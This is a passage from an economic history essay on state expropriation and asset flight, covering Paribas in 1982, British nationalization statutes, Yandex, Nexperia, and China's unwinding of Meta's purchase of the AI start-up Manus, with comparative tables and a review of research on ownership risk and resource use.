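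The nationalized bank then negotiated with Pargesa over Paribas-Suisse. In February 1982 it held 47.5% of the Swiss bank, so Pargesa can't still have had the 60% that Brooks reported. The two sides agreed to manage the Swiss bank as equals, and it kept its name and its place in the Paribas network. In May 1984 Pargesa sold another 22.5% back to the French group, which then held 70% of the shares but had to accept that Pargesa would keep an equal say in management. In Belgium, Paribas was still the largest shareholder in Copeba, with 37%, and a Paribas executive chaired the company.

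Moussa's warnings about foreign partners were partly right. Warburg ended some of its cross-shareholdings with Paribas in 1983. Sun Hung Kai stayed despite its threat to leave, and Paribas doubled its stake in the Hong Kong group's brokerage to 10%. The state also took over Indosuez, the rival Suez group's international bank, with its foreign network intact. In 1982 Indosuez opened four branches, five subsidiaries and six offices. However, Malaysia didn't allow banks owned by foreign states, so Indosuez had to turn its branch there into a local bank and keep only 30%. State ownership restricted French banks in particular countries, but it didn't cause the general loss of business that Moussa had predicted.

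### What British law allowed the state to undo

British ministers had the kind of law that Delors lacked. They needed it because the old owners of the steel companies would run them for at least ten months knowing that they were going to lose them. The *Iron and Steel Act 1949* (vLex, 1949) became law on 24 November 1949, but the minister couldn't appoint anyone to the new state steel corporation until 1 October 1950.

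UK Parliament's *Commons Sitting of 2 May 1949* (1949) lists the clauses that dealt with the period before nationalization. One banned the transfer of steelworks, another allowed the corporation to recover transferred assets, and a third covered payments to shareholders. The minister, George Strauss, told the Commons that the ban would begin when the bill became law, while the clause on payments reached back to the bill's introduction. That clause therefore covered payments made while Parliament was still debating the bill.

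The *Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act 1977* had a fuller version of these rules. It used two cut-off dates, both earlier than the Act. The "initial date" applied mainly to disposals and contracts, and the "safeguarding date" mainly to payments.

| What the company did before the transfer | Period covered | Remedy | Who could begin it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold or leased out a works without approval | From the passing of the Act | The deal was void, and the tribunal could award damages | The state corporation |
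| Transferred a works or patent to an outsider | From the initial date | The outsider had to give up the property | The state corporation, with the minister's permission |
| Let go of a wholly owned subsidiary | From the initial date | The state could take the subsidiary too | The minister |
| Paid a special dividend or returned capital | From the safeguarding date | The tribunal could order people to make good the loss | The state corporation |
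| Signed an unusual contract that was likely to lose money | From the initial date | The company had to cancel what remained of the contract | The state corporation |

The corporation could also claim compensation for losses from bad contracts signed after the safeguarding date. An independent arbitration tribunal decided disputed cases. Most of the powers expired within three to nine months of the transfer, which limited how long buyers and former directors were exposed to claims.

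The rule on payments matters most when the law fixes compensation in advance. Suppose a company is worth 100 and the state has promised its shareholders 100. If the company then pays them a special dividend of 30, they end up with 130 and the state gets a company worth 70. The tribunal could order the responsible directors, and in some cases the people who benefited, to repay the 30. The minister could instead approve the dividend on condition that compensation was reduced, if holders of three-quarters of the affected shares by value voted to accept the reduction.

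The tribunal had to consider what the company could have foreseen when it signed a contract, so signing before Parliament passed the Act was not in itself an excuse. A contract was safe if the tribunal was satisfied that nobody had meant it to defeat the Act or any provision they could reasonably have expected the Act to contain.

MPs argued over directors' personal liability in 1949, according to UK Parliament's record of the debate. The Conservative Reginald Manningham-Buller wanted to protect any director who had not known about a banned sale or had not consented to it. Ian Mikardo, a Labour member, replied that a director could refuse to read the papers and then plead ignorance, or vote against a sale he knew would pass and still share the proceeds. The Commons rejected the amendment by 241 votes to 115. Another Conservative fairly objected that the ban covered any equipment in a works,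 even a shed or a tractor, so directors would have to check every minor sale. The 1977 Act reduced this problem by letting the minister approve whole classes of transaction.

Similar clauses probably would not have returned Paribas-Suisse to France. The British rule on subsidiaries covered only those the company had wholly owned, and a Swiss company might have refused to recognize a foreign minister's order. The tribunal could have pursued directors at home, but only for a net loss, which would have been small if Pargesa had paid a fair price. The *Industry Act 1975* came closer to this situation. If control of an important British manufacturer changed hands against the national interest, the minister could take its shares or assets with the Treasury's approval. But this power was designed for domestic manufacturers, whose factories a buyer couldn't quickly move.

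### Whether the clauses worked

It is unclear whether a state corporation ever used these powers against a former owner. Parliament repealed the 1977 clauses in 2004, long after the deadlines for using them had passed, so the repeal isn't evidence either way. If there were no cases, the threat might have deterred owners from stripping their companies, or they might never have intended to.

The clauses had a larger gap, which was neglect. An owner who cancels a repair or puts off buying a new machine hasn't transferred anything or signed a bad contract, so a tribunal has nothing to reverse. The limits on payments reduced the reward for neglect, and the 1977 Act controlled ordinary dividends as well. If a company can't pay its shareholders the money it saves by skipping a repair, that money goes to the state along with the company. But fixed compensation still gives shareholders no reason to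 approve the repair.

There is little evidence that British owners cut investment while they waited for nationalization. Tata Steel's *History of British Steel* refers to years of insufficient investment before the state took over about 90% of steelmaking in 1967, but doesn't give a cause. Parliament had repealed the 1949 Act in 1953, and steel owners may have invested less because they feared a second nationalization. But poor profits would also have reduced investment, and only a comparison of each company's spending with the dates of elections and bills could distinguish the two causes.

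The more recent *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* deals with neglect directly by letting a British minister order a steel company to keep using particular equipment, whereas Venezuela's reversion law made oil companies deposit money for repairs. UK Construction Media's *British Steel Taken into Public Ownership* (2026) reports that the government intervened in April 2025 to keep the Scunthorpe blast furnaces running after talks with British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, broke down.

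The state took over British Steel on 16 July 2026, one day after the nationalization act became law. A minister told the Commons that the transfer took place outside working hours because of commercial and diplomatic sensitivities, and apologized for bringing the regulations into force before Parliament had seen them (Westminster Brief, *British Steel*). Acting quickly leaves less time for asset flight and for Parliament to examine the takeover.

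### How domestic owners differ from foreign ones

Kennecott could ask Washington to press Chile, and British ministers had to consider the diplomatic consequences when they dealt with Jingye. French shareholders in Paribas had no comparable ally. Moussa's foreign partners were a weak substitute. The transfer to Pargesa did more, because it gave a foreign company control of the Swiss bank. The French government could still put pressure on Paribas, but it now also had to bargain with Pargesa.

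Governments can also punish domestic managers more easily than foreign ones. France could prosecute Moussa at home, and the British laws put directors' own money at risk. Mexico could do little to an American oil executive in New York. A domestic company that moves its assets abroad may therefore protect its shareholders while exposing the people who arrange the move to punishment, which helps to explain why Moussa's board abandoned him so quickly.

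A legislated price gives shareholders less reason to take such risks, provided it is reasonable and a court will enforce it. It does less to deter managers, who lose control of the business and may receive no compensation for it. White writes that Moussa regarded the bank's foreign success as his own achievement. Moussa therefore had a reason to resist even if the shareholders were going to receive full value.

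Domestic owners can also hope that the next election will reverse a nationalization, as happened with British steel in 1953. The French right won the 1986 election and returned Paribas to private shareholders, only a few years after the state had taken it over.

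## Yandex, Nexperia and Manus: technology moved across borders, 2022–2026

Between 2022 and 2026, Russia, the Netherlands and China each tried to keep a technology company whose value lay largely in software, patents and skilled people. Russia let Yandex's Dutch parent keep a few small AI businesses once the parent had sold the rest at a steep discount. The Dutch government froze the assets of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, because it believed the chief executive was moving technology abroad. Nexperia's owner disputes the case against him, and the company has since split in two. China made Meta give up Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. Fear of seizure was at most one of several reasons for the companies' moves.

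### Why Russia let part of Yandex go

Yandex ran Russia's dominant search engine, along with large taxi, delivery and online shopping businesses. Its parent, Yandex N.V., was a Dutch company listed on Nasdaq in New York. Nasdaq halted trading in its shares days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and many of Yandex's engineers left Russia. In June the European Union put sanctions on Arkady Volozh, the co-founder and chief executive, who resigned. Later that year Yandex traded its most politically sensitive services, its news page and blogging platform, for a food delivery business owned by VK, a social media company with state-linked owners.

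In July 2023 the Russian government took temporary control of the local subsidiaries of Danone and Carlsberg, which gave other foreign owners good reason to fear the same. Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent of Yandex's Russian business, was already working on a sale. In February 2024 it agreed to sell that business for 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion, to a group of Russian managers and investors that included a fund connected to the oil company Lukoil. The deal closed that July. Yandex N.V. took payment partly in cash and partly in its own shares.

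Russian rules made sellers from "unfriendly" countries accept a discount of at least 50% on the assessed market value. That implies the Yandex business was worth at least 950 billion roubles, and that the parent's shareholders gave up at least half of that value in return for permission to sell. For them, this was much like expropriation with partial compensation, except that the buyers benefited from the discount. The government might have allowed them even less if it could have run Yandex just as well without its managers and engineers. But the rule covered foreign sellers in general, so the price is weak evidence of how Moscow valued Yandex.

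The terms suggest why the government agreed. According to the parent's announcement, the businesses it was selling accounted for more than 95% of the group's revenue and about 95% of its assets and staff. The sale gave domestic owners nearly everything the government cared about, including the search engine. An outright seizure might have driven out more of the engineers who kept these services running. The units that stayed with the parent earned little and worked mainly outside Russia, so the government would have gained very little by blocking their departure.

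### What the Dutch parent kept

The parent kept a cloud computing business for AI, the self-driving car developer Avride, the data-labelling company Toloka and the online school TripleTen. It also kept a data centre in Finland and about 1,300 staff. In August 2024 it renamed itself Nebius Group. Volozh had returned to run it after the European Union lifted its sanctions on him.

A year later, Nebius announced a contract to supply Microsoft with computing capacity worth $17.4 billion through 2031, more than three times what the buyers had paid for the whole Russian business. Nebius needed a great deal of Western money and Nvidia's most advanced chips to win that contract, and American export controls would have kept those chips out of Russia. Its engineers probably couldn't have built the same company in Moscow. Much of their value depended on leaving, so the contract's value overstates what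 the Russian government gave up by letting them go.

Yandex N.V. got technology and people out of the Russian state's reach, but it paid heavily to do so. The state had consented, so nobody had to hide the transfer. In Nexperia's case, the Dutch government says it found out about the transfers only while they were under way.

### The allegations at Nexperia

Nexperia, headquartered in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Karremans (2025), then economic affairs minister, writes in *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn*, a timeline he gave parliament, that Chinese investors bought the company in 2017 and the Chinese firm Wingtech acquired a majority in 2019. Because of this ownership, Britain forced Nexperia to sell a chip factory in Newport, Wales, and Germany excluded it from subsidy programmes. In late 2023 Nexperia itself approached the Dutch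 ministry to discuss how to ease concerns about its ownership.

American restrictions made the matter more urgent. In December 2024, the United States added Wingtech to its Entity List, which restricts what companies may buy from American suppliers, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A later American rule would extend those restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, Nexperia had promised the Dutch state to change its governance because of this rule but failed to do so. Van Gerven (2025), in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*, reports that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, resisted changes that would have let Nexperia qualify as a fully Dutch company and avoid the restrictions. Zhang had also founded Wingtech, so accepting the changes would have meant giving up his own side's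 control.

Karremans writes that on 18 September 2025 his ministry received its first reports that money, technology and knowledge, including intellectual property rights, were moving improperly to a foreign company. Zhang controlled and largely owned that company, which wasn't part of the Nexperia group. Karremans says Wingtech supported the transfers. He also describes advanced plans to close Nexperia's European factories and research sites, or greatly reduce their role, once enough of these assets had moved.

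Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025), citing unnamed people close to the situation, adds that Zhang planned to ship machines out of sites in Germany and the UK and to transfer patents from the Netherlands to China. The sources described plans, so their account doesn't establish that any machine left.

NL Times reports that Nexperia ordered $200 million worth of wafers, the thin discs from which chips are made, when it needed only about $75 million worth. Some of the surplus was reportedly destroyed. The supplier was WSS, a struggling Chinese company in which Zhang had a stake. If the report is right, Zhang had a motive unrelated to governments, since protecting the business from seizure would not have required buying about $125 million of surplus wafers.

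Much of the case against Zhang came from people whose own positions were at risk. NL Times says that three European executives asked the ministry for help when it became clear that Nexperia would face American sanctions. Zhang had been limiting the powers of European managers, and the company had announced their dismissal. Their account may still be true, and they were the people best placed to notice transfers, but their stake in the dispute is a reason to wait for documents.

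Wingtech's side says the cause was politics. According to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*, lawyers for Zhang and Wingtech told a court in January 2026 that he was a successful entrepreneur coping with geopolitical difficulties and that the Dutch intervention had "blindsided" the company.

### A freeze and a court case

On 30 September 2025 Karremans used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no Dutch minister had used before. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, his order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel for up to a year. Ordinary production could continue. The state didn't take any shares or run the company, so its power was narrower than in a nationalization. But the order was well suited to stopping asset flight, because it took effect at once, without a debate in parliament,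 and stayed secret until 12 October.

The day after the order, several of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that specializes in company disputes, to investigate the company's management. The court suspended Zhang on 2 October. After a hearing, it confirmed the suspension, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. The government says it had no part in the case. Wingtech said the two measures were coordinated and called them a "systematic and illegal deprivation" of its rights, according to Caixin's *Wingtech Demands Return of Nexperia Control After Dutch Freeze Pause* (2025).

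The court measures hurt Wingtech more than the government's order did, because the order only let the government veto changes, while the court took away the owner's votes. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's statement on its February 2026 ruling, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, says the measures weren't expropriation, because the shares still belonged to Wingtech's holding company and the transfer was temporary. That is legally correct, but for Wingtech an indefinite loss of control looks a lot like creeping expropriation, even though it happened suddenly. Techzine's *Nexperia denies that it intends to harm Wingtech shareholders* reports that Nexperia made up 57% of Wingtech's assets and that Wingtech's own auditor said it couldn't see the chipmaker's figures. Nexperia replied that it had given the auditors all the support they needed.

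### Whether flight or intervention came first

The sequence of events helps to separate the possible causes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Nexperia opens talks with the Dutch ministry |
| December 2024 | The United States puts Wingtech on the Entity List |
| July 2025 | Dutch officials also begin talks with China, whose consent some solutions would need |
| 18 September 2025 | The ministry receives its first reports of transfers |
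| 25 September | Karremans decides in principle to intervene |
| 29 September | It becomes clear that the new American rule will cover Nexperia |
| 30 September | Karremans issues the order |
| 4 October | China restricts exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites |

On the minister's account, the asset flight began before the government intervened. The reports arrived twelve days before the order and a week before his decision. He decided four days before the American rule appeared, which also weakens the suspicion that the Dutch were simply carrying out American policy. In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, Karremans says that he acted without consulting or taking instructions from any other country. But Nexperia and the ministry had already been discussing how to avoid the American rule, so it could have influenced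 his decision before it was published.

Zhang had reasons for concern well before September, because in those talks his company had spent almost two years discussing changes that would reduce Chinese control. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber found indications that he had changed Nexperia's strategy without internal consultation "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". If so, the transfers were caused by fear of American restrictions rather than of Dutch intervention. The claim that the Dutch order blindsided Wingtech supports this reading, since a company that didn't see the intervention coming can't have moved its technology to avoid it.

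Blame can be hard to assign once each side is watching the other. Suppose a technology is worth 100 to its owner, who would lose all of it if the state intervened first, and moving it abroad costs 15. The owner will move it if they think intervention is more than 15% likely. Suppose the state would lose 50 if the technology left, but intervening would lose it 30 through disrupted supplies and damaged relations. The state will intervene if it thinks a move is more than 60% likely. Both will wait if each expects the other to wait, and both will act if each expects the other to act. If both act, each can truthfully say that it was responding to the other.

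An outside event can set this off. If American sanctions cost the owner 20 while the technology stays where it is, and moving it would avoid that loss, the move pays even if the Dutch state poses no threat. The Dutch government then sees the technology leaving and steps in. That is probably the best account of Nexperia on the present evidence, with Zhang's private interest in the receiving companies as a second motive. Its weak point is that the transfers are undated. If they began before the United States listed Wingtech in December 2024, self-dealing would explain more of what happened and sanctions much less. The court ordered an investigation into these matters, but it doesn't normally publish investigators' reports.

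### China's reply and the divided company

Nexperia's European plants make wafers, and its Chinese plants cut them up and package the finished chips. In Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), the head of its Chinese arm said that about 70% of shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan. When China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites on 4 October, carmakers soon ran short of chips. The Dutch authorities controlled the headquarters, but they couldn't supply Europe without the Dongguan plant. Like Eaton and Gersovitz's inflexible plant, Nexperia was hard to run in pieces, though its owners had probably arranged it that way to save money.

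The Dutch gave way first on the order. Karremans suspended it on 19 November 2025, after the United States and China reached a trade deal that covered Nexperia's exports. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) calls the suspension a constructive step after China had shown goodwill over supplies. Loyens & Loeff point out that Nexperia still had to tell the minister about any transfer of production equipment or knowledge between its sites. The court measures, which were China's main complaint, stayed in place.

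The intervention also caused a larger separation than the one it was meant to stop. The Dutch side cut off wafers to the Chinese plants in 2025, and the Chinese arm looked for local suppliers. ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026) reports that the Chinese arm's chief executive, John Chang, said in November 2026 that it had a Chinese supply chain from design to manufacture, and that delivery times for some parts had fallen from 12–16 weeks to 4–6. The claim may be optimistic, because the company was still moving existing products to that supply chain and Chang had customers to reassure.

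The Dutch and Chinese sides of Nexperia each accuse the other of taking the business away. In Telecom Live's *Nexperia accused by parent Wingtech and Chinese unit of plotting to move*, Wingtech says the Dutch side is building a supply chain without China, and the Chinese arm demands a halt to expansion in Malaysia. The Dutch side says the Chinese arm broke internal agreements and set up a competitor. Both accusations are plausible, because once supplies had stopped in October 2025, each half needed a replacement for the other whether or not it had wanted a split.

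### Nexperia in late 2026

In September 2026 Wingtech was seeking 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, from Nexperia and others for carrying out the Dutch measures, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). In early November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese arm. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that a Dutch court also granted an injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the European Union. Wingtech rejected all the allegations.

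A court in Dongguan, China, barred six respondents from selling Nexperia shares or disposing of certain intellectual property, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Later that month the Dutch Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop interfering and to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China. It may be right that the ruling has no effect there, and the Dutch court could then punish Wingtech only through property it can reach, mostly Nexperia itself.

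The court-appointed managers had proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations and accept a minority stake in the rest, with outside investors taking control. Wingtech called this an expropriation of its investment. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the managers then said they would gauge interest in a majority or minority stake, but denied that they planned to divide the company. If they sell a majority stake against Wingtech's wishes, its claim of expropriation will be much easier to defend, even if the buyers pay a fair price. TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026) reports that the interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said a reunion with the Chinese operations was still possible.

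### Manus moves to Singapore

Butterfly Effect, a company founded in Beijing in 2022, launched the AI agent Manus in March 2025. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for its users, so the company had no factories to divide. According to an AFP article in Anews, more than 3.5 million people applied for early access, and Chinese state media treated the product as a symbol of national innovation. In May the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that valued the company at almost $500 million.

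A few months later Butterfly Effect laid off dozens of staff in Beijing and Wuhan, moved its core people to Singapore and blocked users in China. Commentators call this "Singapore-washing", a Chinese start-up relocating to reach foreign money and customers and to distance itself from Beijing. It looks like a clear case of asset flight, since the company moved its people and knowledge while it still could.

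But an unnamed source with knowledge of the company told AFP that the main cause of the move was an American investigation of Benchmark, under rules that restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The source said Butterfly Effect had planned to send only a small team for the American market, then moved everything because of the investigation. Butterfly Effect didn't respond to AFP. The source may well have wanted the move to look less like an escape from China, but Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal shows how far*, gives some support for the claim. He notes that the news site Semafor had reported the investigation in 2025, well before China objected. He adds that a Singaporean company could hope to buy Nvidia chips that the United States wouldn't let a Chinese one have.

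Manus probably moved more to get American money and chips than to escape a Chinese seizure. Nothing suggests that Beijing was threatening the company in mid-2025. As with Nexperia, pressure from Washington seems to have started the move, and another government then reacted to it.

### The exit bans and the order to unwind

Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, for a reported $2 billion. Ten days later China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the deal complied with laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March 2026 reports appeared that the authorities had stopped two Manus co-founders, who lived in Singapore, from leaving China. Gordon, who cites the *Financial Times* for this, writes that Beijing routinely imposes exit bans on people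 it may investigate.

On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. It acted under 2021 rules on national security reviews of foreign investment. Butterfly Effect was still registered in China, which gave the agency a company to regulate even though the business was in Singapore. Meta said the purchase had complied fully with the law.

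Meta obeyed and barred Manus staff from its internal data systems from the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus said on 11 August that it would soon be independent again. It resumed independent operations on 1 September with its founders in charge, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Later that month it was hiring for eleven positions to build products for China, the market it had left a year earlier.

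China had other ways to put pressure on the parties, so the exit bans may not explain this result on their own. Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, and Chinese government agencies could have made trouble for those advertisers. The founders also had families, careers and investors to think about. The bans did make the order much harder to ignore, because a buyer of an AI start-up is paying mainly for its team, and China could now stop this team's leaders from leaving. It could do so only because they had gone back to China, and the order would have been considerably weaker if they had stayed in Singapore.

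### What each government controlled

| Company | What the government controlled | What lay outside its reach | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex | Permission to sell, and almost the whole business | AI teams abroad and a Finnish data centre | Russian owners have the main business and Nebius is independent |
| Nexperia | The Netherlands: the parent company, through orders and courts. China: the packaging plants and exports | For each side, the other's factories | Divided, with lawsuits in both countries |
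| Manus | Two founders and a company registered in China | The Singapore office and money already paid out | Separate from Meta |

Russia's power to refuse permission gave it a lot of leverage over Yandex's Dutch parent, which wanted to take out money that was mostly tied up in Russia. It would have had almost no leverage over someone who only wanted to leave with an idea.

The Dutch courts had power over a parent company, which in principle gave them power over its factories in Germany and Britain too. France had counted on the same kind of control at Paribas, until outside investors took control of its Swiss subsidiary. But the courts couldn't enforce their power where another state told local managers to ignore it. The Chinese plants had their own buildings, workers and customers, and once the Chinese government supported them, a ruling from Amsterdam couldn't make them ship anything.

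China's hold over the Manus founders was more personal and more effective than either. Founders may be the most important asset of a company built on tacit knowledge. They can move abroad more easily than a factory can, but unlike patents or money, they have relatives and may want to go home. A government that detains them may still get no useful work from them. China got Manus away from Meta, but the company's main product is still aimed at users overseas.

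This approach could also hurt China. Sherlock Xia, a lawyer, told AFP that the order sent a "clear signal" that a company can no longer shed its Chinese identity by relocating. If founders understand it that way, some will keep their companies in China. Others may set up abroad from the start, before there is any Chinese company to regulate, as Gordon suggests and Eaton and Gersovitz's model would predict.

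### What could not be undone

China could cancel Meta's ownership of Manus, but it couldn't easily recover the money paid to investors. Gordon cites a Bloomberg report that investors such as Tencent and HongShan had already received their share of the price. If the $75 million round bought 15% of the company in May 2025 and nothing diluted that stake, it was worth about $300 million when Meta bought Manus seven months later. An investor that has passed such a profit on to its own backers can't easily return it. A quick sale can therefore protect investors even if the state later reverses it, while the founders remain exposed.

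Knowledge is just as hard to return. Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team by April and had access to its systems until June. Ending that access stopped further exchange, but people on both sides kept what they had learned over five months. The companies could delete data, though, and AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) reports that Manus would erase what certain users had generated since 29 December, the day Meta announced the purchase.

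The suspension of the Dutch order didn't reunite Nexperia's Chinese and European operations. By then the Chinese plants had begun replacing wafers from Europe, and the European side had begun replacing packaging done in China. With each new supplier, the two sides need each other less. A court can return Wingtech's votes in a day, but rebuilding the shared production chain would take far longer.

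## What the cases share and what statistical studies add

The table compares ten cases in which a state took a firm's property or tried to control where that property went. The anticipation period starts with the first clear sign that someone at the firm, or close to it, took the danger seriously. The lengths are approximate because owners rarely record when they begin to worry.

| Case | Main assets | Anticipation period | What the firm did | How the state answered | Who ended up with the value |
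|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican oil, 1938 | Oil fields and refineries | At least a year of general risk, two weeks of immediate danger | El Águila kept developing a new field; Mexican Petroleum closed wells and moved oil to a port | Nationalized the companies and later paid compensation | Mexico got the fields; by Maurer's estimate, the main companies recovered at least their market value |
| Kennecott in Chile, 1971 | A copper mine | About 15 years | Sold 51% and turned the proceeds into a guaranteed loan | Nationalized the rest and deducted "excess profits" | Chile got the mine; Kennecott recovered most of the loan but under a third of the value of its remaining shares |
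| Anaconda in Chile, 1971 | Copper mines | About two years | Sold 51% on credit | Nationalized the rest and stopped paying | Chile got the mines; Anaconda eventually received about 84% of their book value |
| Venezuelan oil, 1976 | Oil concessions | Up to 18 years | Cut investment and exploration | Required deposits for repairs, then nationalized early | Venezuela got the industry for $1.0–1.3 billion |
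| ExxonMobil in Venezuela, 2007 | Oil projects | About three years | Put a Dutch company above the projects | Demanded majority control | Venezuela got the projects; ExxonMobil has an unpaid award of about $985 million |
| Helmerich & Payne, 2010 | Drilling rigs | Unclear | Stored its rigs, because of unpaid bills by its own account | Accused it of hindering production and seized the rigs | Venezuela got the rigs; the company is still suing |
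| Paribas, 1982 | Foreign banking subsidiaries | Nine months after the election, with some planning before it | Lost its Swiss bank to outside investors; Brooks believes the chairman planned this, but he said Paribas opposed the bid | Nationalized the parent and bought back shares | The state regained 70% of the Swiss bank but had to share its management |
| Yandex, 2024 | Software and staff | About two years | Sold its Russian business at a steep discount and kept AI units abroad | Approved the sale | Russian buyers got most of the business; the Dutch parent became Nebius |
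| Nexperia, 2025 | Chip factories, patents and know-how | Almost two years of talks | The Dutch minister says its chief executive was moving technology abroad; its owner disputes the case | Froze changes to the company's assets; a court suspended the chief executive | In dispute, with the company split in two |
| Manus, 2026 | Software and its founders | No clear threat from Beijing before the move | Moved to Singapore and agreed a sale to Meta | Reportedly stopped two founders leaving China, and ordered the sale undone | Investors reportedly kept their profits; the founders run the company again |

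### Patterns in the cases

States usually kept whatever was fixed to the ground. No company in the table got a mine or an oil field out of the country, but Kennecott and ExxonMobil changed what the government would owe for taking one. Both did so before the seizure began, while the transaction was still ordinary business. Kennecott was collecting on its loan within months, but ExxonMobil has been trying to collect for years.

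Firms with more warning don't seem to have saved more of their assets. The oil companies in Venezuela had the most time and mainly used it to spend less. The technology companies had much less time but moved more, as one would expect, since people and software are easier to move. But American sanctions and investment rules also gave Nexperia and Manus reasons to move that were unrelated to seizure.

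Almost every case has a rival explanation of this kind, such as salt water in Mexico, cheap Persian Gulf oil or Helmerich & Payne's unpaid bills. Nobody can observe what the firm would have done without the threat of expropriation. The cases also contain little good evidence that a company deliberately damaged property. Most accusations came from officials who wanted the assets or were defending a decision to take them, and most denials came from companies with money at stake.

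### The selection problem

These firms are a poor sample of the firms that have feared seizure. People remember them because a government acted, and because a lawsuit, a leaked report or a parliamentary debate left records. A threat that comes to nothing leaves far fewer. A company doesn't announce that it has stopped replacing pumps because it fears seizure, and historians probably don't know about the assets that firms hid successfully. Other companies never invest at all because they fear seizure.

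Seizures are also rare. Even at the peak, between 1960 and 1976, governments expropriated fewer than 5% of the foreign-owned firms in developing countries, by Stephen Kobrin's count.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading the famous cases could be. Suppose 1,000 firms fear seizure and 300 of them prepare for it. Preparation cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, so governments seize 70 of the unprepared firms and 15 of the prepared ones. A historian who studies only the 85 seizures will find that 18% of the firms had prepared, although 30% of all 1,000 did. Suppose instead that preparation alarms officials and raises the risk to 20%. Governments then seize 60 of the prepared firms, and the historian finds that 46% had prepared. The historian can't tell in either case whether preparing helped, because the sample leaves out the firms that kept their property.

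Hajzler's *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* describes data that several researchers compiled on expropriations of foreign direct investment in developing countries from 1900 to 2006. The researchers count "acts", each defined as the forced sale or seizure of any number of foreign firms in one industry in one year. Chile's takeover of five copper mines from three American companies would count as one act.

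About 40% of the expropriation acts since 1960 were in primary industries, mostly mining and oil, although those industries produced only about 22% of developing countries' output. Mines and oil fields are therefore common among the famous cases partly because they were seized disproportionately often. But the data exclude French banks such as Paribas and cover only seizures that happened. Researchers studying how firms behave under threat also need a sample that includes firms that never lost anything.

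### Ownership risk in oil fields and forests

Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, argued that how quickly an insecure owner uses up a natural resource depends on how much money the owner must spend first. Many economists had assumed that such an owner would use it up quickly, before someone else could take it.

In their model, π is the chance that the owner loses the asset before next year and r is the interest rate. A dollar due next year is worth (1 − π)/(1 + r) dollars today. With interest at 5% and a 10% chance of loss, that is about 86 cents, as if the interest rate were almost 17%.

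Suppose a stand of trees is worth 100 now and will be worth 112 next year. An owner safe from expropriation waits, because 112 next year is worth about 107 today. To an owner at risk of expropriation it is worth only 96, so that owner cuts the trees now. Suppose also that an oil company can spend 100 on a well that will bring in 115 next year. That income is worth about 110 today to a secure company and about 99 to an insecure one, so the insecure company doesn't drill. The risk of expropriation therefore speeds up logging, which needs little except labour, and slows down oil production, which needs expensive equipment.

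Bohn and Deacon had no direct measure of expropriation risk, so they built an index of ownership security from political data. It combines a country's type of government with the frequency of events such as revolutions, assassinations and constitutional changes. They weighted each item by how well it predicted investment across the whole economy, then tested whether the index also predicted the use of oil and forests. The table shows the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in security, a typical gap between countries.

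| Outcome | Sample | Difference where ownership is more secure |
|---|---|---|
| Oil wells drilled | 643 country-years | 46% more |
| Oil output as a share of reserves | 687 country-years | 25% more |
| Change in forest cover, 1980–85 | 71 countries | About 2.3 percentage points more growth, or less loss |

The forest difference is about half the average change over those five years. The published version, by Deacon and Bohn (2000), keeps the conclusion that ownership risk can slow the use of a resource.

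These are correlations between countries, and the oil results depend on that comparison. When Bohn and Deacon allowed for fixed differences between countries, the index no longer had a significant effect on drilling or output. They point out that the index varies mainly between countries and changes little over time. Other differences between stable democracies and the rest, such as better access to credit, could therefore account for the oil results.

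They also looked at output over time within each of 25 countries and found that the index mattered in only seven. Production was faster when ownership was more secure in four of these, including Mexico, and when it was less secure in Iran, Iraq and Oman. The Mexican result can't reflect a foreign company's fear of expropriation, because the state had run Mexico's oil industry since 1938.

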